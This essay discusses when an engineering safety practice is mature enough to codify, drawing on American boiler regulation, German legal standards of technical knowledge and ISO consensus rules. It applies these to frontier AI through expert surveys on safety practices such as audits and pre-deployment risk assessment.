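# Judging whether an engineering safety practice is mature enough to codify, with frontier AI as the test case

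## What it means to codify a safety practice, and what bad timing costs

Codifying a safety practice means writing it into a standard, code or law, so that inspectors, customers and courts can hold others to it. Engineers have done this with boilers, lifts, electrical wiring and aircraft. Often the practice starts as the habit of a few careful firms or insurers, and later a committee or legislature decides that it is good enough to require of everyone. How well that decision turns out depends on both the practice and the timing. Lawmakers can lock in the wrong remedy if they act before anyone understands the hazard, and people die in the meantime if they wait until decades after engineers have found the right one.

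### How a standard gains legal force

The usual definition of a standard comes from *Standardization and related activities* (2004), a vocabulary that the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish jointly, better known as Guide 2. ISO confirmed its eighth edition as current in 2024. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, quotes the definition, under which a standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Its purpose is to bring the best achievable order to some field, by giving people rules or guidance that they can apply again and again to what they do or produce. A note to the definition, which the Croatian standards institute HZN prints alongside it, adds that standards should rest on "the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". The note only recommends this, so a committee can reach consensus on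 a practice that nobody has tested, and the result is still a standard.

A standard that meets the definition becomes binding only through something external, most directly legislation. Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules* lets the state's boiler board write its own rules or adopt those "formulated by a recognized engineering organization". A 1957 Maine bill, Maine Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels*, would have tied the state's rules "as nearly as practicable" to the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), including later amendments. Under such wording, a private committee's future revisions become part of public law. Legislators can also keep a standard formally voluntary but reward those who follow it. The European Union presumes that a firm meeting the designated standards complies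 with the law, while other firms have to show compliance by other means. A law can also refer to technical knowledge in general terms without naming a document, as German law does with its three levels.

Contracts can have a similar effect. A dominant buyer can insist that suppliers meet a standard, which Roberts and Ziosi describe as a "New Walmart Effect", and an insurer can refuse to cover equipment that falls short. Certification makes such demands practical because an outside body checks the product or organisation, so the buyer need only ask for the certificate. A World Trade Organization agreement also encourages countries to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. In common-law countries, a judge or jury deciding whether a manufacturer took reasonable care may treat the relevant standard as evidence of what a careful firm would have done,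 even if no statute or contract mentions it.

### Results, processes and methods

Rule-makers can codify three kinds of requirement. A result requirement specifies an outcome but not how to achieve it, such as that a boiler must not burst at its working pressure. A process requirement specifies how an organisation manages the hazard, for instance by registering every boiler, having a qualified inspector examine it and keeping the reports. A method requirement specifies the engineering itself.

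The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Inspection of Riveted Boilers* gives a good example of a method requirement, from the 1971 edition of the ASME code. If a cylindrical shell has an inside diameter of more than 36 inches, the builder must close its lengthwise seam with a butt joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge under a riveted strap. A lap joint, in which one plate overlaps the other, is allowed only on smaller shells and at pressures up to 100 pounds per square inch.

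One law can combine rules about method, process and result, as South Carolina's Boiler Safety Act of 2005 does (printed in the bulletin of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors). Its method rule directs builders of new boilers to follow the ASME code or another nationally recognised one. Its process rules set up registration and inspection. Its result rule lets the state permit an unusual design if the applicant proves that it offers "an equivalent degree of safety".

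These requirements call for different amounts of knowledge, so a field can be ready for a result requirement long before it is ready for a method requirement. Boiler engineering was in that position in the early nineteenth century. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on system safety, tells the history in an essay reprinted in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Engineers had quickly learned a good deal about thermodynamics and the strength of engine parts, but they knew little about how pressure built up in a boiler, how corrosion affected it or why it exploded. Lawmakers could still make owners answer for deaths, and England and the United States passed laws compensating the families of passengers killed through neglect. A sound rule on plates and seams had to wait for research. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent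 six years studying boiler explosions, with the first technological research grant the US government ever made, and much of its work refuted popular theories about steam.

A rule can be ready to codify and still have little effect, however. The compensation laws included no inspection criteria or qualifications for engineers, and they did not reduce the number of explosions. A duty to achieve a result does little to prevent accidents if nobody can tell beforehand whether a given boiler meets it.

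### Codifying too early

Codifying a practice too early can lock in a weak or mistaken one and then discourage better ones. Public pressure led makers of high-pressure steam engines to fit safety valves and fusible plugs, which were meant to melt and release the steam when a boiler overheated, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson explains that the designers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and assumed operators would be conscientious, when in fact operators had little training and a financial motive to override the devices. She sees the same haste in software engineering, where organisations had begun to mandate techniques without evidence that they worked. Rules that make people change their passwords on a schedule are a more familiar example.

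A premature rule discourages better practice because a company with a better method than the one the rule names must break the rule, pay for both methods or argue for an exemption. Inspectors train on the named method, and suppliers tool up for it. Revision is also slow. ISO takes 18 to 36 months to develop a standard, according to Roberts and Ziosi, and a statute can take far longer to change.

American steamboat law shows how codified rules can fall behind practice. Meier (1903), in *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service*, complained on behalf of the boiler makers of "antiquated laws". When his committee met the federal board of supervising inspectors in January 1902, the board could correct some of its earlier rulings, but only Congress could bring the rules further into line with modern practice. Senator Frye's reform bill of 1892, drafted in private and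 apparently modeled on British rules, would have written into law looser material specifications than those American makers had already adopted. Some of its provisions would also have forced a large part of the country's inland and coastal shipping out of service. The makers, shipping interests and the inspection service's own representatives all urged its defeat. Meier spoke for an industry that objected to bad regulation, and some of its members may have objected to any regulation, but his complaint about the material specifications is specific.

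Codifying a practice too early does less harm if the requirements allow equivalent designs, or if standards bodies publish provisional documents while the practice is still changing, but neither approach eliminates the harm.

### Codifying too late: American steam boilers

Codifying a practice too late leaves known protection unused. American boilers are the classic case, partly because the country regulated boilers on vessels half a century before those on land.

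The Commissioner of Patents estimated that 233 steamboat explosions killed 2,562 people between 1816 and 1848. In 1852 Congress passed a law that Leveson calls the first successful example of regulatory legislation in the United States. Meier thinks less of its treatment of materials, because it only required makers of boiler plate to stamp each plate with their name, the place of manufacture and the type of iron, and it set no penalty. Penalties for false stamps were added in 1872, and the inspection districts got testing machines in 1877. Meier's earliest figures, for a period beginning in 1858, show one death for every 138,700 passengers carried. In the decade ending in 1888, there was one for every 2,347,400. These figures cover every kind of accident, and steel was replacing wrought iron in boilers over the same years, so inspection does not account for all of the seventeenfold improvement,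 though an improvement that large is hard to explain without it.

Congress passed nothing similar for locomotives or for stationary boilers in factories, mills and farms. ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* counts 159 boiler explosions in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the society's first decade. Meier's association of boiler manufacturers, founded in 1889, campaigned for state inspection laws in 1890, 1891, 1892, 1895 and 1896, and failed every time. Legislators worried about the burden on people who used portable boilers on farms and oil wells. Those boilers most needed inspection. From 1886 to 1896, 1,985 explosions were reported in country districts, compared with 157 in cities and towns, where most of the steam power was.

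Shortly before eight in the morning on 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and brought down a large part of the building, which caught fire. The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), the report of the company that insured the boiler, gives 58 dead and 117 injured. The National Board also gives 58 deaths but puts the injured at 150. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* mistakenly dates the explosion to 10 March; both the insurer's report and City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018) give 20 March.

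The boiler dated from 1891, and an inspector had passed it as sound less than three months before. It failed along a lengthwise lap joint. Cracks in such joints begin on the hidden face where the two plates touch. Until a crack breaks through, it leaks no steam and nobody can see it from inside or outside the boiler. The insurer's magazine, The Locomotive, called these cracks "well-known sources of danger" and said this one might have been impossible to detect. The insurer had an interest in that conclusion because its own inspector had approved the boiler. But state inspectors and other insurance inspectors told the inquest the same thing, and the district attorney found no evidence that anyone was criminally responsible. He put the moral responsibility on whoever had devised the lap-joint boiler.

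Engineers already knew about this kind of failure. The same magazine had described another lap-joint explosion only two months earlier, from an old fracture about five feet long, as a transcription titled *1905 Lap Joint Boiler Explosion* (2010) records. They also had an alternative in butted-plate construction, which Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* lists among the developments of 1860 to 1899. Brennan dates the Hartford insurance company's specifications to 1888. Engineers could also compare the American record with that of Britain, which had enforced high standards in the late nineteenth century. In 1905, according to Leveson, boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. Those are raw counts, and the United States had about twice as many people and presumably more boilers, but that does not come close to explaining a ratio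 of 27 to one.

The lap joint itself may not have been the cause. Steam enthusiasts discussing the insurer's report blame the punching of rivet holes, which hardened the surrounding metal, and point out that many lap-joint boilers ran safely for decades. The 1971 ASME rule partly fits that view, since it still allowed lap joints on small shells at low pressure. It would not have allowed one on the Grover boiler, which was 72 inches in diameter.

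Massachusetts already required every boiler to have a fusible plug to guard against low water. The Grover boiler had one, and searchers found it unmelted and in good condition after the explosion, because the water had not been low. The state had codified a device against one cause of explosions but had no rule against another that its own inspectors knew about.

After two years of legislative work, the state created a five-man Board of Boiler Rules in 1907. Histories often date the rules to the same year, though ASME dates their publication to 1908. The rules were short, setting pressure limits, including 25 pounds per square inch for cast-iron boilers, and covering plugs and rivets. Ohio drafted its own laws in 1911, and separate state rules soon became a nuisance. One official later described seeing a boiler with twenty-two stamps on it.

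ASME formed a committee in September 1911 to write one set of rules for everybody. Meier, by then the society's president, had proposed it, and John A. Stevens, a former member of the Massachusetts board, chaired it. Makers, an insurance engineer, a steel producer and two professors sat on it. ASME recounts that some manufacturers opposed limits on steam pressure, and a Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. ASME says the first code, the 1914 edition, appeared in 1915 and had 114 small pages.

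The delay continued even then, because a code protects nobody in a state that has not adopted it. South Carolina held out longest. The National Board counts twenty attempts to pass a law there over thirty years, the last of which succeeded in May 2005, when the code was ninety years old. Supporters had left pressure vessels out of the bill to satisfy the businesses that used them. Weeks before it passed, an explosion in Columbia killed a boiler operator named Tommy Jarvis.

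### Frontier AI and the five tests

Regulators now face the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several have published safety frameworks, which are policies on how they find, assess and limit severe risks from their models, and European standards bodies are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and concluded that traditional standards bodies should keep to well-established "trailing-edge" problems and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster-moving institutions. Their case study was fairness in language models, which they do not present as representative of AI safety in general. Their advice is sensible but incomplete, because someone still has to decide which practices are well established.

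Five tests help judge whether a practice is mature enough to codify. The first is practitioner consensus, which means that people competent in the field agree the practice is right, without sustained and reasoned opposition. The second is validated measures, which evidence has shown to be repeatable and to track the safety property they stand for. The third is a stable threat model, an account of what can go wrong, or who may attack and how, that will not change so fast that the practice ends up guarding against the wrong thing. The fourth is an operational track record, the evidence from real use, in hours, uses or miles, of how often the practice fails. The fifth is technology readiness, which grades the practice's development from 1, for a basic principle that someone has observed, to 9, for a system proven in real operation.

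## The three levels of technical knowledge in German law

German statutes on dangerous technology contain very little engineering detail. A typical statute sets a safety goal, lays down a licensing procedure and requires operators to keep to a level of technical knowledge that it names but does not spell out. German law has three such levels: the generally acknowledged rules of technology, the state of the art, and the state of science and technology. They differ in how settled knowledge has to be before operators must act on it. Anyone codifying a safety practice has to answer a similar question.

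### Why the statutes leave the engineering open

Lawyers call such a provision a general clause. *Technische Regelsetzung im Selbstverwaltungsbereich in Deutschland und Europa* (2010), an article in energie | wasser-praxis, the magazine of the German gas and water association DVGW, traces the method back to the Prussian legal code of 1794, which required builders to follow the acknowledged rules of architecture. *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), from the same magazine, notes that the drafters put this duty in the chapter on crimes and their punishment.

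A legislature that wants more precision can copy a technical rule into the statute or refer to one dated edition of it. This makes the requirement clear, but the legislature has to amend the law whenever engineering knowledge advances. Referring to whatever edition is current avoids these amendments. German constitutional lawyers mostly reject that method where the standard would bind people directly, because parliament would be handing its lawmaking power to a private association. The Maine boiler bill of 1957, which incorporated later amendments to the ASME code, would have met this objection in Germany.

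A general clause avoids both problems but is vague. Marburger (1981), in *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, gives the example of an engineer checking whether a concrete ceiling will bear its load. Knowing that the ceiling must comply with the acknowledged rules hardly helps him, because he needs its thickness, the mix of the concrete and the arrangement of the steel. Officials and judges turn to expert witnesses for such details, and to the standards of private bodies such as DIN, the German standards institute, and VDE, the electrical engineers' association. In 2010 energie | wasser-praxis put the number of German legal provisions that refer to private standards at about 8,000.

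### The Kalkar decision

On 18 December 1972 the licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300 at Kalkar, a fast breeder reactor, which produces plutonium fuel while it runs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked, and the local administrative court rejected his suit. The higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia objected to the statute itself. Section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act allows a licence only if the applicant has taken the precautions against damage that the state of science and technology requires. The judges thought that parliament itself had to set more concrete criteria for a technology with such consequences. According to an abstract of their decision, *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* (1978), they believed the section violated the separation of powers, parliamentary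 democracy and the rule of law. They referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

That court upheld the section on 8 August 1978. The official reports print the decision as BVerfGE 49, 89, and an abridged English translation appears as the Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978). The judges agreed that only parliament may decide whether the country uses nuclear energy, but found that parliament had done so by passing the Atomic Energy Act. Kalkar was a prototype, and nobody would have to decide on industrial use of breeders before the 1990s. If the feared dangers became probable in the meantime, the legislature would have a duty to act again. (It never had to take the decision on industrial use. Engineers finished the reactor, but it never went into operation.)

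The remaining complaint was that the section was too vague. To answer it, the court compared the three wordings that a legislature can choose from and put them in order (pages 135 and 136). It observed that all three shift the work of giving the law specific content from parliament to the authorities and, if somebody sues, to the courts. The court accepted this for the sake of what it called a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights". It reasoned that fixing a safety standard in rigid rules, if that was possible at all, would hold back both technical development and the protection of the public, and would be "regression at the expense of safety". The court concluded that people had to put up with some legal uncertainty where parliament could otherwise pass only impractical rules or none.

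This argument is most persuasive for a technology like the breeder, with which hardly anybody had experience. It would not have justified leaving the lap joints of steam boilers to a general clause in 1905. The court left the choice of wording to the legislature's discretion. Statutes use all three levels, depending on how great the danger is and how well engineers can control it.

### Generally acknowledged rules of technology

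The classic definition of the lowest level comes from a criminal case. The German penal code punished builders who endangered others by breaking the generally acknowledged rules of architecture. In 1910 the Reichsgericht, then Germany's supreme court, held that a rule belongs to this category only if the people who actually build are generally convinced that it is necessary. Scientific proof that the rule is correct, or its teaching in universities and textbooks, is not enough on its own. The rule still qualifies if a few practitioners reject it or have never heard of it.

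Practitioners must therefore be convinced of a rule, and it must also have proved itself in practice, which energie | wasser-praxis calls indispensable. Where a German statute refers to acknowledged rules, it adds, the relevant experts are those who work in Germany, whatever their nationality. A foreign standard can become an acknowledged rule only once people in Germany have used it and most of the experts there think it has proved itself. According to the 2005 article, European product law does not use clauses that refer to acknowledged rules because it lacks rules that all member states acknowledge.

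Section 49 of the Energy Industry Act, a modern example, requires operators to build and run energy installations so that they are technically safe, and in doing so to observe the generally acknowledged rules of technology. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, authorities and courts may confine themselves to finding out what most practitioners think, without deciding whether they are right. The drawback, the court noted, is that a law of this kind always lags behind technical development.

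### State of the art

A state-of-the-art clause removes that delay by dropping the requirement of general acceptance. The main statutory definition is in section 3(6) of the Federal Immission Control Act, which covers air pollution, noise and similar harm from industrial plants. It defines the state of the art as the stage of development of advanced processes, equipment or ways of operating at which it appears assured that a measure is suitable in practice for limiting emissions or keeping the plant safe. Section 5 requires operators of licensed plants to take precautions that match the state of the art.

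A measure can therefore be state of the art even if most of the industry still does something else, but it cannot be only an idea. Marburger reads the definition as requiring experimental trials that make the measure's suitability appear assured. An annex to the Act requires authorities to consider comparable processes that plants have already run successfully, and to weigh a measure's cost against its benefit. According to energie | wasser-praxis, the prevailing opinion of leading experts determines what is state of the art, whereas the acknowledged rules depend on the view of a wider circle of experts, users, consumers and public authorities.

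This makes the judge's task harder. Suppose three plants have fitted a new filter, forty others have not, and the filter's maker and the plants' owners have each brought an engineer to court. Under an acknowledged-rules clause, the court could nearly decide the case by counting plants. Under a state-of-the-art clause, it has to take up the engineers' dispute and determine whether the filter is suitable, what it achieves and whether the emission is avoidable at a reasonable cost. In practice, the federal government takes over much of this work by issuing technical instructions with emission limits, which authorities apply to individual plants.

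### State of science and technology

Section 7(2) no. 3 of the Atomic Energy Act goes further still. Operators must take whatever precautions the latest scientific findings show to be necessary, and if engineers cannot yet build one of them, the authority must refuse the licence. The biggest difference from a clause that refers to the state of the art is that the law can require more than is currently feasible.

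Even so, the Act does not require certainty. The court described scientific knowledge as approximate and always open to correction by new experience. It allowed a licence if, by the standard of practical reason, serious damage appears practically out of the question. Citizens have to bear the risk that remains. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident that authorities may accept.

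Sources disagree about how much cost matters here. The court's wording suggests that only the limits of human knowledge end the duty to take precautions, and energie | wasser-praxis likewise gives cost no role in averting danger. Marburger doubts that anybody can apply this literally. The duty would never end, because engineers can improve almost any safety standard if they ignore cost. He argues that where the line between danger and acceptable risk is unclear, operators may stop once the probability of damage is low enough and further protection would cost out of all proportion to the gain. His reading is more workable, and he too would ignore cost when the danger is clear.

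The hardest question is what to do when scientists disagree. The Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) answered it on 19 December 1985 in a case about the first partial permit for a nuclear power station at Wyhl on the Upper Rhine. An administrative court in Freiburg had annulled the permit in 1977 because the design had no shield against a bursting reactor pressure vessel. A higher court reversed that decision in 1982, and the Federal Administrative Court upheld the reversal.

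Its ruling gave the licensing authority and the judges different duties. The authority must consider every scientifically tenable view, not just the prevailing one, including concerns that rest on theory and calculation alone, and it must cover the remaining uncertainty with cautious assumptions. Judges check whether the authority investigated thoroughly and assessed the evidence without arbitrariness. They may not decide the scientific dispute themselves, as the Freiburg court had done. Rülle-Hengesbach (2008), a lawyer for residents who wanted the Biblis B reactor in Hesse shut down, quotes a summary of this rule by the state's highest administrative court: judges may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes, or the resulting risk estimate, with their own.

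Her clients stood to lose from the rule, and she argued that such limited review is hard to square with the constitution's guarantee that citizens can take the state to court. She could also point to a case in which review had been effective. In 1995 a court in Rhineland-Palatinate examined how the authority had assessed the earthquake risk at the Mülheim-Kärlich power station and annulled the first partial permit, and in 1998 the Federal Administrative Court (Bundesverwaltungsgericht) let that judgment stand. The limit on judges has nevertheless lasted. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Atomrechtliche Genehmigung* (2012), a ruling on a store for spent fuel at the Unterweser plant, still refers to judicial review as restricted by the role the law reserves for the executive.

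Marburger, writing four years before Wyhl, thought that an outsider's findings should in principle count as much as the prevailing view, but only if they had been tested by experiment and had withstood attempts to refute them. Otherwise, he warned, the level meant to give the most safety would leave more room for error than the two below it, and might allow a higher risk. The Wyhl ruling gives more weight to untested concerns. The two positions are easier to reconcile if one separates a reason for caution from a remedy. An unconfirmed theory that a vessel might burst can justify a wider safety margin, but it is a much weaker basis for relying on one particular device to prevent the burst.

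### When a published standard counts as an acknowledged rule

ISO/IEC Guide 2, the vocabulary that supplied the definition of a standard, also defines two of these terms. An "acknowledged rule of technology" is a technical provision that a majority of representative experts acknowledge as reflecting the state of the art. The "state of the art" is the developed stage of technical capability at a given time, based on the relevant consolidated findings of science, technology and experience.

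These definitions fit the German levels badly. Under Guide 2 an acknowledged rule reflects the state of the art, but in German law it usually lags behind, which is why the legislature needs both terms. "Consolidated findings" also describes something more settled than a process that a few advanced plants have tried out. An English-speaking engineer and a German official can therefore agree that a measure is "state of the art" and mean different things. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses the phrase in a third sense.

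A note in Guide 2 adds that a technical document is presumed to be an acknowledged rule at the time of its approval if the interested parties worked on it together through consultation and consensus. German law has similar presumptions, some of them in statutes. Under an ordinance of 1937, electrical installations had to follow the acknowledged rules of electrical engineering, and VDE's provisions counted as such rules. The Energy Industry Act presumes that gas installations follow the acknowledged rules if they comply with DVGW's rules.

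Marburger explains that under such a statutory presumption, the judge can still examine whether the standard really states an acknowledged rule. The presumption decides the question only if the evidence leaves it open, and then the committee's collective expertise prevails over that of a single expert witness. A firm that follows the standard benefits from the presumption, but there is no presumption that a firm using another method has broken the law. energie | wasser-praxis is somewhat stricter and expects such a firm to prove that its method is also generally acknowledged.

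Opponents can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard is faulty or out of date. The leading example is a ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, on 14 May 1998 (case VII ZR 184/97) about the sound insulation of a building. A builder normally promises, even if the contract does not say so, that the work will meet the acknowledged rules when the customer accepts it. The court held that DIN standards are private technical recommendations, not law, and that they may match the acknowledged rules or fall behind them. A builder who complied with the current DIN standard can therefore still have delivered defective work if the customer's expert shows that good builders had come to insulate better.

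Locher-Weiss (2025), a construction lawyer, concludes in slides for a conference on sound insulation that the acknowledged rules require more than a standard that is out of date and less than one that is ahead of practice. An ambitious standard becomes an acknowledged rule only once builders have adopted it and found that it works.

The sound-insulation standard DIN 4109 shows how long a gap can last. Nocke, Schneider and Burkhart (2025), in *90 Jahre Schallschutz*, report that its minimum requirements have hardly changed for decades, and they consider even the 2018 version legally doubtful for housing. It is far from clear what the acknowledged rules for homes are instead. The research service of the Bundestag, the German parliament, cites a 2007 judgment under which a supplement to DIN 4109, or the upper two grades of a guideline from the engineers' association VDI, may offer clues. Locher-Weiss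 lists two parts of DIN 4109, the supplement and the VDI guideline as candidates, but puts question marks after most of them. Since specialists still have this much trouble with sound insulation in housing after ninety years of written rules, the presumption can't be expected to save much work in a young field.

### One measure at all three levels

As an invented example, suppose that engineers want to fix sensors to the wall of a pressure vessel to pick up the sound of a growing crack before anyone can see it. Such hidden cracks destroyed the Grover boiler in 1905. The table sets out what an operator would have to do at four points in the sensor system's history, depending on which level the statute refers to.

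| What people know and do | Acknowledged rules of technology | State of the art | State of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research shows that cracks can become dangerous between inspections and that monitoring is necessary, but no sensor survives the heat | No duty to monitor | No duty to monitor | No licence until sensors work or another precaution removes the danger |
| Two operators have run sensors successfully on working vessels | No duty to monitor | Duty to monitor, if the cost is in proportion | Duty to monitor |
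| Most operators use sensors and have years of good results | Duty to monitor | Duty to monitor | Duty to monitor |
| A few plants have proved a much better method | Sensors are enough | Sensors are no longer enough, if the cost of the new method is in proportion | Sensors are no longer enough |

In the first two situations, a statute that sets a higher level protects people whom an acknowledged-rules clause would leave exposed, possibly for decades, but it relies on thinner evidence. Two successful trials may have been lucky, and the research may be wrong about how fast cracks grow. Such mistakes can be corrected under a general clause, because the authority applies it afresh to each new licence and the duty changes with the evidence. If a legislature or committee had written those particular sensors into a fixed text after the second trial, operators would have to keep buying them until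 someone amended the text, even if the third trial failed.

For this reason, a flexible legal reference suits the higher levels better than a fixed technical text does, and a detailed text is safest once a practice has become an acknowledged rule. German institutions roughly follow this pattern. According to energie | wasser-praxis, private bodies such as DIN and VDE write most of the rules at the lowest level, while public committees and the authorities do most of the work at the other two. The magazine complains that the public committees hardly ever let outsiders file objections to a draft. It speaks for a private rule-writer and so has an interest in making this criticism, but it is right that open objection is a good way to find out whether a rule is generally accepted.

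Firms planning large investments cannot tell what a flexible clause will require of them, and Marburger saw the long licensing procedures for nuclear plants as a sign of this. He proposed that a binding regulation set the protective goals and basic design principles, such as having several independent safety systems, and that technical rules with a rebuttable presumption cover the details. A clause whose requirements change with the evidence also does not automatically bring old plants up to the new standard. According to Rülle-Hengesbach, Hesse's nuclear regulator noted in 2005 that Biblis B "of course" fell short of the current state of science and technology. In 2008 it nevertheless refused to revoke the licence.

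### How far the levels blur

In practice the boundaries are much less sharp than the table suggests. energie | wasser-praxis defines acknowledged rules to include rules that have not yet proved themselves, as long as the prevailing opinion expects them to do so in the foreseeable future, which comes close to the state of the art. To identify the state of the art, authorities applying the Immission Control Act look for processes that have succeeded in operation, which comes close to acknowledged rules. The magazine acknowledges that people sometimes treat the two levels as the same, but argues that if they were, the Constitutional Court would not have needed three levels. But the court was describing the choices open to a legislature, and did not show that an expert witness can reliably distinguish measures on adjacent levels.

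Legislators have made matters worse by inventing more terms. The legal literature lists about forty versions of the general clause. Marburger singles out the Chemicals Act of 1980, which refers in different sections to the state of scientific knowledge in the singular and in the plural, to the "respective" state of scientific knowledge, to "secured" scientific knowledge, and to secured findings in safety engineering and occupational medicine. There are supposed to be rules for these findings as well. Lukes (1981), in *Technischer Sachverstand und Rechtsentscheidung*, accepts that technical law needs open terms but calls this variety harmful. He adds that the Immission Control Act itself departed from what lawyers had previously understood such terms to mean. He wants fewer terms, with their content graded to make clear whose expertise decides at each level.

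The blurring matters least at the extremes, since nobody would confuse a pressure limit that every boiler inspector has applied for thirty years with a precaution that exists only in a research paper. The difficult cases lie between acknowledged rules and the state of the art, where a practice works and has spread to part of an industry. Classifying it then depends on how many practitioners accept it and how long it has worked. The German IT security association TeleTrusT has tried to make that judgment less arbitrary by scoring measures separately for recognition and for proof in practice.

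## Testing for agreement among practitioners

Germany's Reichsgericht held in 1910 that a building rule counts as acknowledged if the people who actually build are generally convinced of it. The court did not say how to find that out. A judge can ask an expert witness, but someone drafting a standard has to ask practitioners across the field, and the answers will depend on whom they ask and how they word the question.

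### What standards bodies mean by consensus

Consensus has a weaker meaning for standards bodies than in everyday speech, where it suggests that everyone agrees. Guide 2 defines it as general agreement with an "absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important group with a stake in the result, reached by a process that tries to hear all sides and reconcile their arguments. A note adds that consensus need not be unanimous.

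Under the sixteenth edition of ISO/IEC's directives for technical work, the committee's leaders decide whether opposition is sustained. To qualify, objectors must have stated their view at a minuted meeting and held to it, and the view must be incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. They must also represent an important part of the interests concerned. If they do not, the leaders record the objection and carry on. If they do, the leaders must try in good faith to resolve it but do not have to succeed, and the objectors can appeal but have no veto.

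National members later vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries that take an active part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. For example, if only active members vote and the result is twenty to ten, the draft reaches two-thirds but fails because a third of the votes are against it. If four of the ten opponents gave no technical reasons, the count becomes twenty to six and the draft passes.

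That last rule would be useful in any test of consensus because it requires opponents to explain themselves. The weak point is the leaders' discretion, since they decide case by case whose interests count and may have spent years on the draft. Committees represent interests as well as expertise, so makers, buyers and officials can settle on a figure that none of their engineers would have chosen. That is a good reason for German courts to let parties rebut the presumption that a consensus standard states an acknowledged rule.

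### How to run the test

Testing for agreement should start with a description of the practice precise enough for an inspector to tell whether a firm follows it. In 1900 practically every American boiler maker would have agreed that seams should be strong. Fewer would have agreed that lengthwise seams need a butt joint, and fewer still that the requirement should begin at a diameter of 36 inches. People can agree that something should be done but disagree about how to do it or how well, so a survey that covers only the first point cannot support a rule that specifies all three.

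The next step is to decide who counts as competent, and to write down the criteria before anybody knows what the candidates think. For boilers, the list would include people who had built, inspected, insured or operated them. The list should extend beyond enthusiasts for the practice without filling up with people who have never tried it.

The next step is to check what each person stands to gain or lose. A maker who has tooled up for lap joints will lose money if the rule changes, and a firm that sells inspections will profit. Leaving out everyone with a stake would remove most of the people who know about boilers, so it is better to record the stakes and compare the groups. Because makers and insurers want different things, agreement between them is stronger evidence than a larger majority among makers alone.

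The organisers also have to set the threshold for agreement before they see the results, because one chosen afterwards is worthless. No threshold is correct for every purpose, but *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a good recent model. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then answer again. For ratings on a five-point scale, it required at least 90% of answers to lie within one point of the median and more than 60% to fall exactly on it. A panel split 55 to 45 between "highly" and "primarily" responsible would fail, even though all its answers are within one point of each other.

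Finally, the test should record the reasons for dissent. A reasoned objection offers some evidence that the practice would fail under specified conditions or that an alternative is better. The burden on owners of portable boilers was a proper concern for legislators, but it was not evidence that inspections miss cracks. An objection from a single engineer who had cut open a lap joint and found a crack that inspectors had missed would have deserved more attention.

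### Two surveys of AI experts

Frontier AI is a good example because researchers have twice run something close to this test on it. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed specialists in April and May 2023 about companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They invited 92 people, and 51 (55.4%) replied. Respondents rated up to 50 statements about what the companies should do, from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2).

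On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed somewhat or strongly with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. All but one respondent (98%) agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, test models for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits and hire outsiders to attack their models in search of weaknesses. The least popular practice, notifying other companies before deploying a powerful model, still had an average score of 0.4. Disagreement was highest, at 16.2%, on whether companies should avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing ones.

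This is strong evidence that specialists thought something should be done, but weak evidence about what. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, and they left open why, how and when each practice should be carried out. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. At a workshop held for the same invitees during the survey, participants listed obstacles to best practices, including a lack of suitable criteria for audits and for tests of dangerous capabilities, two of the practices with 98% support.

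On independence, about half the respondents worked at AI companies. They agreed with the statements more than the others did, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia, even though they would have to follow the rules. The researchers had taken some of the statements from what companies were already doing or planning, so company staff were partly approving their own practices. They were less supportive of pausing development when a model proves dangerous (1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else) and of notifying a government before deployment (0.5, against 1.5 for academics), but much more supportive than the others of letting rival companies examine their models. None of these differences on single statements was statistically significant, which is unsurprising with groups of 13 to 25 people.

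In August 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked a harder question in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*. Respondents had to judge whether each of 27 measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Of the 303 people approached, 76 (25%) completed the survey and another 29 started but did not finish it.

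Support was lower than in 2023. Depending on the risk, between 70% and 91% of experts agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. The range was 70% to 86% for risk assessments before deployment, 62% to 87% for outside audits, and 51% to 78% for limits, set by a third party, at which a company would have to stop development or deployment. These percentages are more useful to a rule-maker than the near-unanimity of the earlier survey because they show which measures experts expect to work against which danger.

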